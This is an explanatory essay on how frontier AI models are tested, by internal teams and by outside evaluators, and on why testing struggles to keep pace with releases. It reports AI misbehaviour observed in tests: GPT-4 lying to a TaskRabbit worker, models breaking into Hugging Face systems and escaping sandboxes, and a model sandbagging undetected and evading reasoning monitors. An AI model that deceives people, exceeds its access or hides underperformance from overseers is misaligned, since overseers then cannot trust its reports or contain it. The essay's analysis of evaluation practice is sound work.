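# Third-party AI testing and why internal evaluation teams fall behind

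## What AI testing is and who carries it out

AI testing means finding out what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, and whether the safeguards around it work. The companies that build the most capable models, called frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their own staff test models before release, and they also let nonprofits, paid specialists and government institutes test them. In September 2026, executives of six companies signed a voluntary commitment to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Auditors and evaluators do different jobs, though people in the field use both words loosely.

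### Evaluation, red teaming, audit and assurance

An evaluation is a structured test of a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards. OpenAI tested GPT-4o, which it released in 2024, for the abilities it would need to copy itself and gather resources. One task in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) was to load an open-source language model onto a cloud account. GPT-4o scored 0% over 100 trials, though it completed some of the intermediate steps. An evaluation's score depends a good deal on how attempts are counted. The same model scored 95% on OpenAI's coding interview for researchers, which is less alarming than it sounds because OpenAI gave credit if any one of 100 attempts was right.

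OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) defines red teaming as "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" by testers who try to think as an attacker would. OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts to help test GPT-4. One tester connected the model to a literature search, a molecule search, a synthesis planner and a tool that checks whether a chemical is on sale, then asked it to find a compound similar to a leukaemia drug that could be bought, which it did. When the tester tried to order one of the proposed chemicals, the supplier insisted on a university or laboratory address. The compound arrived at the tester's home anyway, and OpenAI could not tell why. A fixed list of questions would not have revealed that the chemical could be delivered there. The drug was a harmless choice, but the same steps could lead someone to substitutes for a dangerous compound.

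An audit is an independent check of a company's claims and practices against a standard, using information that the public doesn't have. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues divide the work into evaluation, which measures something, and verification, which checks whether a claim is true. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) comes close to an audit. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed the redacted and unredacted drafts that Anthropic gave it, which argued that the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. It's less clear what standard METR could have held Anthropic to, since the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, conceded in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities were lacking.

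Assurance is the confidence that an outsider can reasonably place in a finding once someone has checked it. A government agency relies on assurance when it buys a model on the strength of an audit without running all the tests itself. Brundage and colleagues grade assurance in four levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the fourth, they can rule out that the company deceived them on anything material. The upper two levels aren't feasible yet, and Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the first, so METR's review can't rank higher than that on this scale. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) instead uses "assurance" to mean a continuing and possibly voluntary effort to examine and improve a system. In that paper, "audit" covers only the check of the technology and has connotations of punishment.

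### What a test can ask

Capability tests, such as the GPT-4o trials, measure the most a model can do. A low score may reflect a weak model or an unskilled tester, so evaluators put much of their effort into elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through tools, prompts or extra training.

Other tests measure how a model tends to behave when nobody is pushing it towards a particular act, such as whether it lies or does things that nobody assigned. This tendency is easy to confuse with capability, as happens in the best-known anecdote in the field. In a test before GPT-4's release, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment. The lie worked, which is fairly solid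 evidence that the model can deceive a person. It is weak evidence that the model tends to lie, because the testers had set the task and prompted the model to reason out loud. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the full technical report on the test also shows that people did much of the work around the model.

The remaining question is whether the company's safeguards work, which concerns the company more than the model. In 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. These vulnerabilities would exist even if a model behaved perfectly in every behavioural test.

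### From a test result to a release

Most frontier developers have set capability thresholds in advance. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to give someone substantial help with a biological weapon, at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold the model back. The Frontier Model Forum describes two rounds of assessment, both run by internal teams. In the first, they assess whether the model crosses a threshold. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and runs the second round to check whether they work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer can add more safeguards and test again, or hold the model back.

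OpenAI developed GPT-4 through repeated testing and fixing. It finished training the model in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts that month. The experts tested early versions with few safeguards, because those show the risks most clearly. OpenAI found that an early version would help users plan attacks and find sites that sell illegal goods. It then trained the model to refuse such requests, built classifiers to detect misuse, and repeated the red teaming as it added each layer of protection. It ran its internal adversarial test of the launch version on 10 March 2023, the month of release. OpenAI reported that the launch version was much safer in most cases, but that many risks remained.

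In the last step, the developer writes a system card, a report published with the model that describes its tests and safeguards. For most outsiders, this report is the main record of the testing.

The developer also makes the release decision. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that its new testing institute would not declare any system safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. An outsider's findings therefore change a model only if the developer acts on them. Developers sometimes do act. Brundage and colleagues report that the British institute and its American counterpart found safety issues in tests, and that developers dealt with them before releasing the models.

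### Four kinds of tester

Internal teams know the system best. Microsoft, for instance, has a standing AI red team. Its director, Victoria Westerhoff, described its work at an October 2024 workshop covered by Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton technology policy blog. The team borrows people from across the company and consults outside specialists on particular harms. Companies that only deploy AI built by others can also test their own products, but any flaws the developer missed remain in the AI they deploy. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

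A hired contractor works to the developer's brief. OpenAI contracted cybersecurity experts to test whether GPT-4 could help someone break into computers. They reported that it could explain some vulnerabilities in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks that exploited them. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "supplementation". The contractor designs or runs tests that the developer uses internally, and nobody expects the result to settle whether the developer's safety claims are true.

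Checking those claims falls more to independent evaluators, who choose their own methods. METR focuses on what models can do autonomously, and Apollo Research on scheming, which is roughly the covert pursuit of goals that the model's developers don't share. Their independence is a matter of degree. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens, the units developers use to measure and charge for model use.

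Government institutes answer to the public and can use secret information. One reason the UK government gave for having an institute was that tests involving national security require very sensitive information, which it believed only governments could use. Its institute is not a regulator.

In practice the categories overlap. At the 2024 workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI sorted her company's outside work into a red teaming network that looks for new risks, specialist assessments (including those by government institutes), and independent research, some of which OpenAI funds. A single evaluator can also do several kinds of work. METR, for example, tests models, reviews developers' written arguments, and attacks their monitoring systems.

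### How testing became a separate service

Outside testing of frontier models for dangerous autonomy effectively began with GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, did the testing, which included the CAPTCHA episode. To find out whether GPT-4 could survive on its own "in the wild", the team put it in a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate to copies of itself. They then examined whether the program could earn money, set up more copies and make itself harder to shut down if given a cloud server, a little money to start with and an account with a language model service. The tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person, installing a language model on a new server and hiding the model's traces on its current server.

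ARC found the model ineffective at replicating itself, but the finding had large gaps, which OpenAI disclosed. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task), although doing so might have changed the result. ARC also never saw the version that OpenAI released, which had a longer context and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to fine-tune the model and test the final version before anyone could reliably judge the launched model.

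The team later left its parent organisation, as the ARC Evals website announced, and continued as METR. By the end of May 2024, METR had published *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, which asked people not to say that it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude in its early work. It called those exercises "informal pilots". METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found and no formal expectation that its findings would affect deployment. Its evaluations were also rare, with none on its public list between March 2023 and the GPT-4o entry in August 2024.

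In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by AI companies. Under its *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies would carry out internal and external red teaming, draw on independent experts, and publish reports that included their safety evaluations. Most already ran internal exercises, but according to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, this was the first time they had all agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release. The commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available, and did not specify who would choose the experts or how long they would have to test.

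Britain launched its AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, building on a government taskforce set up four months earlier, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. At the international summit held that week at Bletchley Park, 11 countries and the leading developers agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations, according to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*. The same year, President Biden created an American institute by executive order within NIST, the standards agency. On 29 August 2024, the American institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) reported. The agreements set up a framework for it to access major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.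 The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By late 2024, then, a developer could have its models tested by a nonprofit, a contractor or a government. More providers have appeared since 2025, and some legislatures have considered compulsory audits.

### Why bring in outsiders

Advocates first cite independence. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, complained at the 2024 workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Freedom to Tinker reported. Brundage and colleagues explain that a developer competes on speed and market position while also deciding whether its own system is too risky to release. Managers who want to meet a launch date can press a safety team to narrow its tests or sign off early. Even without pressure, close colleagues may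 stop voicing doubts. An outsider with no stake in the launch should be freer to object, and buyers or regulators should have more reason to believe the result.

The other reason is that expertise is scarce. Judging whether a model's advice would help someone make a pathogen takes a biologist who knows where such projects usually fail, and judging its hacking ability takes someone who has broken into real systems. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a developer who uses outside specialists doesn't need to keep a large permanent team for every possible risk. Some of the knowledge is also classified, so a company can't simply hire people who have it.

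The two reasons don't always call for the same tester. A virologist on a private contract supplies expertise but not much independence. The Forum also mentions using outsiders as extra staff during periods of intensive testing.

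## Why each release gives an internal team more to test in less time

### The tests behind one release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows roughly how much its staff had to test first. They checked whether the model refuses harmful requests, with separate tests for users under 18 and for tasks in which the model acts on its own. They tried jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, from fixed sets and in longer conversations. They also tried prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. Finally, they tested its medical answers, its conversations with simulated users about mental health, and its accuracy in cases that real users had flagged.

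Those tests fill roughly the first 20 pages. The next 50 cover whether the model obeys restrictions, whether it deceives users, and how well an overseer can tell from its written reasoning what it is doing. The tests for dangerous capabilities start on page 71.

Testing a single risk area can take several projects. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company measured Astra's hacking ability. It ran the model on ExploitBench, a benchmark that asks a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious and more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two undisclosed flaws, which OpenAI then had to report to the software's maintainers. Experts also tested the model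 against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found a way through both. OpenAI concluded from these results that Astra was its first model to reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It then had to test the safeguards that such a model needs.

Many of these tests need more than one version of the model. As with GPT-4, testers measure a model's abilities on a version with weaker safeguards and test the safeguards on the version that customers will get. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company used a "helpful-only" variant, with reduced safety training, to measure how well the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The company also tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards that it applies in production.

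OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. It had prepared at least three configurations of the model, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological risks, received variants with the full production safeguards, one with the biological classifiers switched off, and an unreleased one with no biological safeguards at all. All of them came from the same checkpoint, a saved version of a model at one point in its training.

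Checkpoints add to the testing because a model's abilities can fall as well as rise before release, so a team can't simply apply one checkpoint's results to another. The blogger thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released in November 2026.

### How the rounds multiply

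Suppose a developer makes six releases a year and tests three checkpoints of each. It tests each checkpoint with and without safeguards in five risk areas. That comes to 6 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 180 rounds of testing a year, or about one every two days, weekends included. Because these numbers are multiplied together, a small change to any of them can change the total a lot.

| Illustrative case | Releases | Checkpoints | Versions | Risk areas | Rounds a year |
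|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 180 |
| A third safeguard configuration | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 270 |
| Eleven releases | 11 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 330 |
| Both changes | 11 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 495 |

Eleven releases is a realistic number, since Anthropic released at least 11 models between 5 February and 9 November 2026, according to the dates in its announcements, its system cards and the model list kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. That count treats each paired release of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos as one model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model and that Fable has stronger safeguards. Testers therefore have one release with an extra configuration to test for each pair.

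The calculation overstates the work in one respect, because developers don't start from scratch each time. Anthropic often argues by comparison with a model it has already assessed. In the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), it reasoned that the new model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had judged to pose very low alignment risk (roughly, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions), and showed no new concerning alignment properties. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote the alignment argument as a list of changes from the previous one. thezvi accepts that frequent releases more or less force a company to do this, but he fears it will keep using old arguments after they have stopped being credible, because each change is small enough to dismiss on its own.

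Events in 2026 lend that worry some support. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had left it less certain. The July argument for Opus 5 had relied on the earlier, lower assessment. When a company reasons from one model to the next, a mistake about the first model carries over to the others until someone rechecks it.

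Safeguards can also get worse from one release to the next. Earlier OpenAI models tended to refuse SecureBio's requests for help in evading screening even with the biological classifiers switched off, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely did. The variants with production safeguards refused throughout, so the weakness was in one layer of protection and the public would not have encountered it directly. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task. Resistance to jailbreaks also fell in this release, according to OpenAI's system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and OpenAI adjusted the point at which both GPT-6.2 models refuse high-risk requests. Each fix creates a new version that somebody has to test, and the 180 rounds do not allow for fixes.

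The list of tests also tends to grow. During a July 2026 evaluation, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then turned the hardest tasks from that evaluation into a new test, planting bait to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. OpenAI reported that the older GPT-5.6 Sol took the bait in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. The test appears again in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra and came out less than eight weeks later.

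Other tests accumulate in the same way. OpenAI retests each new model against the jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods, so every successful attack adds a permanent test. Tests for a capability threshold also stay in use after a model reaches it. GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of biological evaluations for the High level and the Critical level above it.

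Individual tests have also become longer. A chatbot can be judged partly on its answers to single questions, but newer models use tools, run code and work through tasks with many steps. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* gives the example of a model that at first refuses a harmful request, then provides the information after the user rephrases the request several times. In a paper of 13 November 2026, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests can miss such behaviour and that testers should follow whole conversations. If Anthropic is right, each of the 180 rounds should be larger than it would have been two years earlier.

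### Release pace and the time for testing

Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one capability index and records which model scores highest. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. Among them, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

This record is an imperfect guide to an internal team's workload because Epoch AI pools the releases of all companies and counts any increase in score as a change of leader, including some within the margin of error. The record is better evidence of the competitive pressure on a release date. The median time between changes of leader is seven weeks, so a developer that tested a finished model for six months could expect the lead to change three or four times in the meantime.

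GPT-4 got roughly six months of safety testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had since cut testing time from months to days, as Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), they said the cuts affected staff and other groups that assess the models, and that testing had become less thorough, with less time and fewer resources for reducing the risks it found. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week. One of them said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

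The sources were anonymous, but the comparison with GPT-4 fits OpenAI's own timeline for that model. When the AI newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, its rules for testing and managing dangerous capabilities. Such a framework sets out which tests a company intends to run, so it can't confirm or refute the claim by eight people that staff had only days to run them.

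The evidence since then is mixed. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported complaints, largely from outside evaluators, that some testers were again getting days where they had once had weeks. But OpenAI has shown that it can hold a model back. After the Hugging Face breach, it paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. It kept a large training run for future versions of Astra on hold until 28 August and delayed parts of Astra's release. It later postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), and told Axios that its new safety requirements could delay other launches.

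These delays gave staff more time on particular models but did little to make releases less frequent. In the 75 days from 3 September to 17 November, OpenAI published four system cards or updates to them, for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra, and the GPT-6.2 models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the second of these, covers largely the same topics as the Astra card from a month earlier, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, health, hallucinations and obedience to restrictions. Even when a developer postpones its flagship model, testing the smaller models can keep its staff busy.

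### Testing before release

A model that is good at hacking and careless about limits could do damage during training, testing or internal use, as the Hugging Face breach showed. In training and tests, the model runs programs on real computers. The developer's staff also use it before customers do, and may give it access to the company's code. Release used to be the natural deadline for safety testing because people assumed a model could do little harm until the public had it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, disputed this in a post that Axios quoted: "A smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already."

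The gap between internal and public use can be long. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and published the model's *System Card* (2026) on 7 April. A test just before publication would have come after six weeks of internal use. Anthropic did hold a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use the model, its first such review. But one day is a short time to review a model that the company later restricted to selected partners because of its hacking ability.

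Both companies have since made such checks routine. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use, and monitoring of everything the model does and the reasoning it writes down. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before internal deployment, and monitoring during training and evaluations. It also argues that some kinds of misalignment are more likely to cause catastrophic harm when the company uses a model itself than when its customers do.

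Early testing adds work for the team, though it can also save effort later. A developer that finds a weakness during training can fix it before the final round of tests, but that round still has to happen because the model keeps changing until release. The early checks also have no obvious end. Once staff are using a model every day, the company needs to keep watching it, since each new training run may alter it.

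Early checks also cover models that a count of releases leaves out. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some of their unreleased models were harder to control in internal tests, and that some might never be released, Exame reported in November 2026. Keeping such a model in-house means the team has no launch date to meet, but Anthropic says it doesn't remove the risk, so the team still has to test the model. Safety concerns can also limit the testing a team can do. Anthropic temporarily suspended some of the tests that gave models internet access while stricter rules came in.

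### Staff and computing power

More work in less time would matter less if the teams had grown to match, but outsiders have little basis for judging whether they have. OpenAI's *Safety overview* and *Path to Astra* describe the tests for Astra in some detail but omit how many people ran them and how many days they had. On computing power, OpenAI writes only that monitoring Astra's use of tools in its products has a "significant compute cost". This monitoring uses computing power for as long as customers use the model.

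A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete in 2025 that safety procedures were "very siloed" and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. In the same article, a spokesperson said the head of OpenAI's internal safety advisory group, who had held the role for two months, made "all of the evaluation calls" about which protections were necessary. If that description was accurate, much of the work passed through one person, and having more engineers run tests would not have relieved that bottleneck.

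Extra people help most with building and running tests, which is largely software engineering. A company can move programmers between teams in about a week, but they won't have the expertise of specialists such as virologists.

### What automation speeds up

The obvious reply is that software should do the testing. Business Standard reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relies on automated evaluations that can run at large scale, alongside deeper assessments by experts. Once a test exists in software, running it on another checkpoint takes computing power but very little staff time. Most of the multiplication in the illustrative calculation comes from repeating the same tests, which software is well suited to do.

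Automated testing sometimes produces impressive results. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks drawn from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, which is more than any human team could work through between releases. In these simulations, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol 59%. OpenAI also uses automated attackers to look for new jailbreaks, so automation now does more than replay old ones.

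Automated tests also make models easier to compare. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment for running a model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping the sandbox. The model used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less certain that the drop would carry over to ordinary use, because Mythos 5.2 said more often than most earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested.

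Even very good automation would leave people with a lot of testing to do. If software could handle four of the five risk areas in the illustrative calculation on its own, people would still have to run 6 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 36 rounds a year, and those would probably be the slow ones.

Anthropic's biology tests of Mythos 5.2 show why. Participants worked with the model on two demanding scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. Each scenario had 16 participants and apparently a limit of 16 hours. If everyone used the full time, they worked 512 hours before any expert graded a report. According to system card passages quoted by thezvi, the graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at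 reviewing literature but poor at judging which of its ideas were new. Grading the reports required people who knew the field, because anyone else could mistake a shallow plan for a sound one.

The same trial had problems with tools and product interfaces, which Anthropic did not necessarily attribute to the model. Such problems can affect how well a test elicits the model's capabilities, so someone has to check whether a broken tool explains a low score before anyone relies on that score.

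People also have to invent the tests. Software can run the bait from the Hugging Face evaluation repeatedly, but OpenAI's staff first had to learn what went wrong in July and decide how to test for it fairly. They had to do something similar when they suspected that ExploitBench had leaked into Astra's training. As models improve, old tests no longer distinguish between them, and faster releases increase the need for new ones.

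Automated monitors need testing too. Part of OpenAI's oversight depends on software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and 28 pages of the Astra card cover how well such oversight works. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past them on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these results come from adversarial tests and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions than Sol overall. But if a model can hide deliberate underperformance, thousands of automated capability tests could all produce scores that are too low for the same reason, and running thousands more would not reveal the problem.

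Finally, someone has to interpret the results. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's own AI research and development. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not met it. thezvi objects that the central estimate was 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, which doesn't rule out a doubling. The day after the release, Anthropic stated in an update to a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, because the threshold also covers expected acceleration and the company expected more from future models. Better measurement might have narrowed the interval, but Anthropic would still have had to decide how much weight to give to models it had not yet built.

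## Why good tests run out and their results are hard to read

### How a test saturates

A capability test works best when models get part of it right and part of it wrong. A test is saturated when models score so high that their scores no longer separate them, and most successful tests reach that point gradually. Benchmark developers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years, according to a January note by METR (2026) on the limits of such tests. At first nearly every model fails. As models improve, their scores spread out, and a gap of ten points probably reflects a real difference in ability. Later the models all solve the easy and middling tasks, so their ranking depends on a few very hard ones, some of which may be faulty. After that, a new model gets the same score whether it is slightly or vastly better than its predecessor.

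In biology, models outscored all the human experts tested while still getting many questions wrong, which left no higher human score to compare them with. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, with a focus on troubleshooting experiments. In April 2026 SecureBio gave it to a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52%, higher than every human expert who had taken the test. By late June GPT-5.6 Sol had outscored every expert on all four of the group's knowledge tests, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. One of the four, World-Class Bio, covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists in the world have. Sol scored 68% on it, about nine points above GPT-5.5.

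These tests can still rank models, since a score of 68% leaves room for higher ones. But evaluators can no longer make sense of the scores by comparing them with those of human experts. It's easy to picture a model that knows as much virology as a typical virologist, but much harder to picture the difference between 52% and 62% when the best human is below both. The human scores are also rough, because experts often answer only part of a test. For example, the one expert who did better than GPT-5.5 on World-Class Bio had answered two questions.

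Models have reached top scores on cybersecurity tests, most clearly on ExploitBench, where GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. Axios reported in July that many frontier models were scoring highly on routine cyber tests. Cisco built its own benchmark because it had no better way to measure its new security models. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, said that if everyone gets 95%, companies may be training on the test. A model can get the same score through skill or by remembering answers, and testers need new problems to tell which, so OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench.

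Another workaround is to pool many tests. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks to judge Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview, and concluded that the model was a major advance in turning known flaws into attacks. A pool of tests stays useful somewhat longer than a single test, but it can't show how far a model's ability extends beyond the hardest task in the pool.

### What a top score leaves open

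A capability test supports a claim of safety mainly when the model fails it. If a model can't carry out one necessary step of an attack, even with good elicitation, the developer can argue that it would be of limited use for the whole attack. Once a model completes every step, the developer can't make that argument, and the score sets only a lower limit on what the model can do.

A top score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous either. SecureBio's scientists judged that a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards gave experts meaningful help on dual-use work (research that could be used for good or harm), but found that a person still had to supply judgement the model lacked. The same version set a record on a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. On most attempts it found a method that worked against a commercial screening algorithm, but the score didn't reflect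 that the method was already known and would be inconvenient to use in practice.

When a capability test is saturated, the developer has to rely more on evidence that its safeguards work, but perfect scores on safeguard tests can also mislead. Suppose a model refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The test therefore rules out a failure rate above about 1%, with 95% confidence. If people sent the model a million similar requests, up to 10,000 could still succeed. This estimate also assumes that future requests will resemble the tested ones, and attackers work hard to find requests that don't.

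METR's January note gives a similar figure for capability tests. Measuring the length of task that a model completes 99% of the time (its 99% horizon) would take roughly 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. Nearly all of those tasks would also have to be sound. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero.

### Measuring ability in hours of human work

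METR's best-known measure has no fixed maximum score. It expresses ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete with a given probability. To calculate it, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve:

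P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t))

Here t is the human time, and METR fits a and b to the model's results. The 50% horizon is the t at which a = b log t, where the model should succeed half the time. According to Understanding AI, GPT-4 could complete tasks that took a programmer about four minutes, and GPT-5 could complete tasks that took about three hours. These times measure the difficulty of the tasks, and models usually finish them several times faster than people do.

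The measure still has a practical ceiling, because METR can only place the curve well if the model fails a fair number of tasks. When a model solves nearly everything, many different curves fit its results about equally well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the specific number literally. *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (The Decoder) reports that METR could estimate only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR then added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

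Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. If a model solves three of them, its success rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 15% to 95%. A model with a true rate of 15% would solve at least three between 2% and 3% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 95% would solve three or fewer about as rarely. The result is therefore consistent with both a model that usually fails long tasks and one that almost always completes them. With 30 successes in 50 tasks, the interval would shrink to about 45% to 74%.

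METR gives a model six attempts at each task, but the repeats are of limited help. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. Repeating a task that a model always solves adds almost no information about how it would do on other tasks of the same length.

The human times are uncertain too. In its January revision of the suite, METR (2026) listed 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. A later check by METR (2026) suggested that correcting errors in task lengths could lower frontier models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

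Even a perfectly measured time horizon would be hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

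### How well the tasks match real work

Critics also object more broadly that the tasks are unlike real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls many of them contrived and complains that METR used a small and biased sample of people to measure how long the tasks take humans. METR concedes part of this. Its human testers have about five years of relevant experience on average but no prior knowledge of the project, so they work more like new hires than established staff. METR also found that models do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program checks the output.

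Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatically scored tests favour tidy tasks, and that company data now show how much this matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. On METR's suite, models released earlier in the year had horizons of 12 hours or more, where the horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The two sets of tasks differ in many ways, including how much a worker needs to know about the company, so the gap isn't a clean measure of METR's error. But neither METR nor I would take a 12-hour horizon to mean that a model can be handed a day's work.

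 For a safety test, overstating ability is also the less dangerous mistake.

### What a harder test costs

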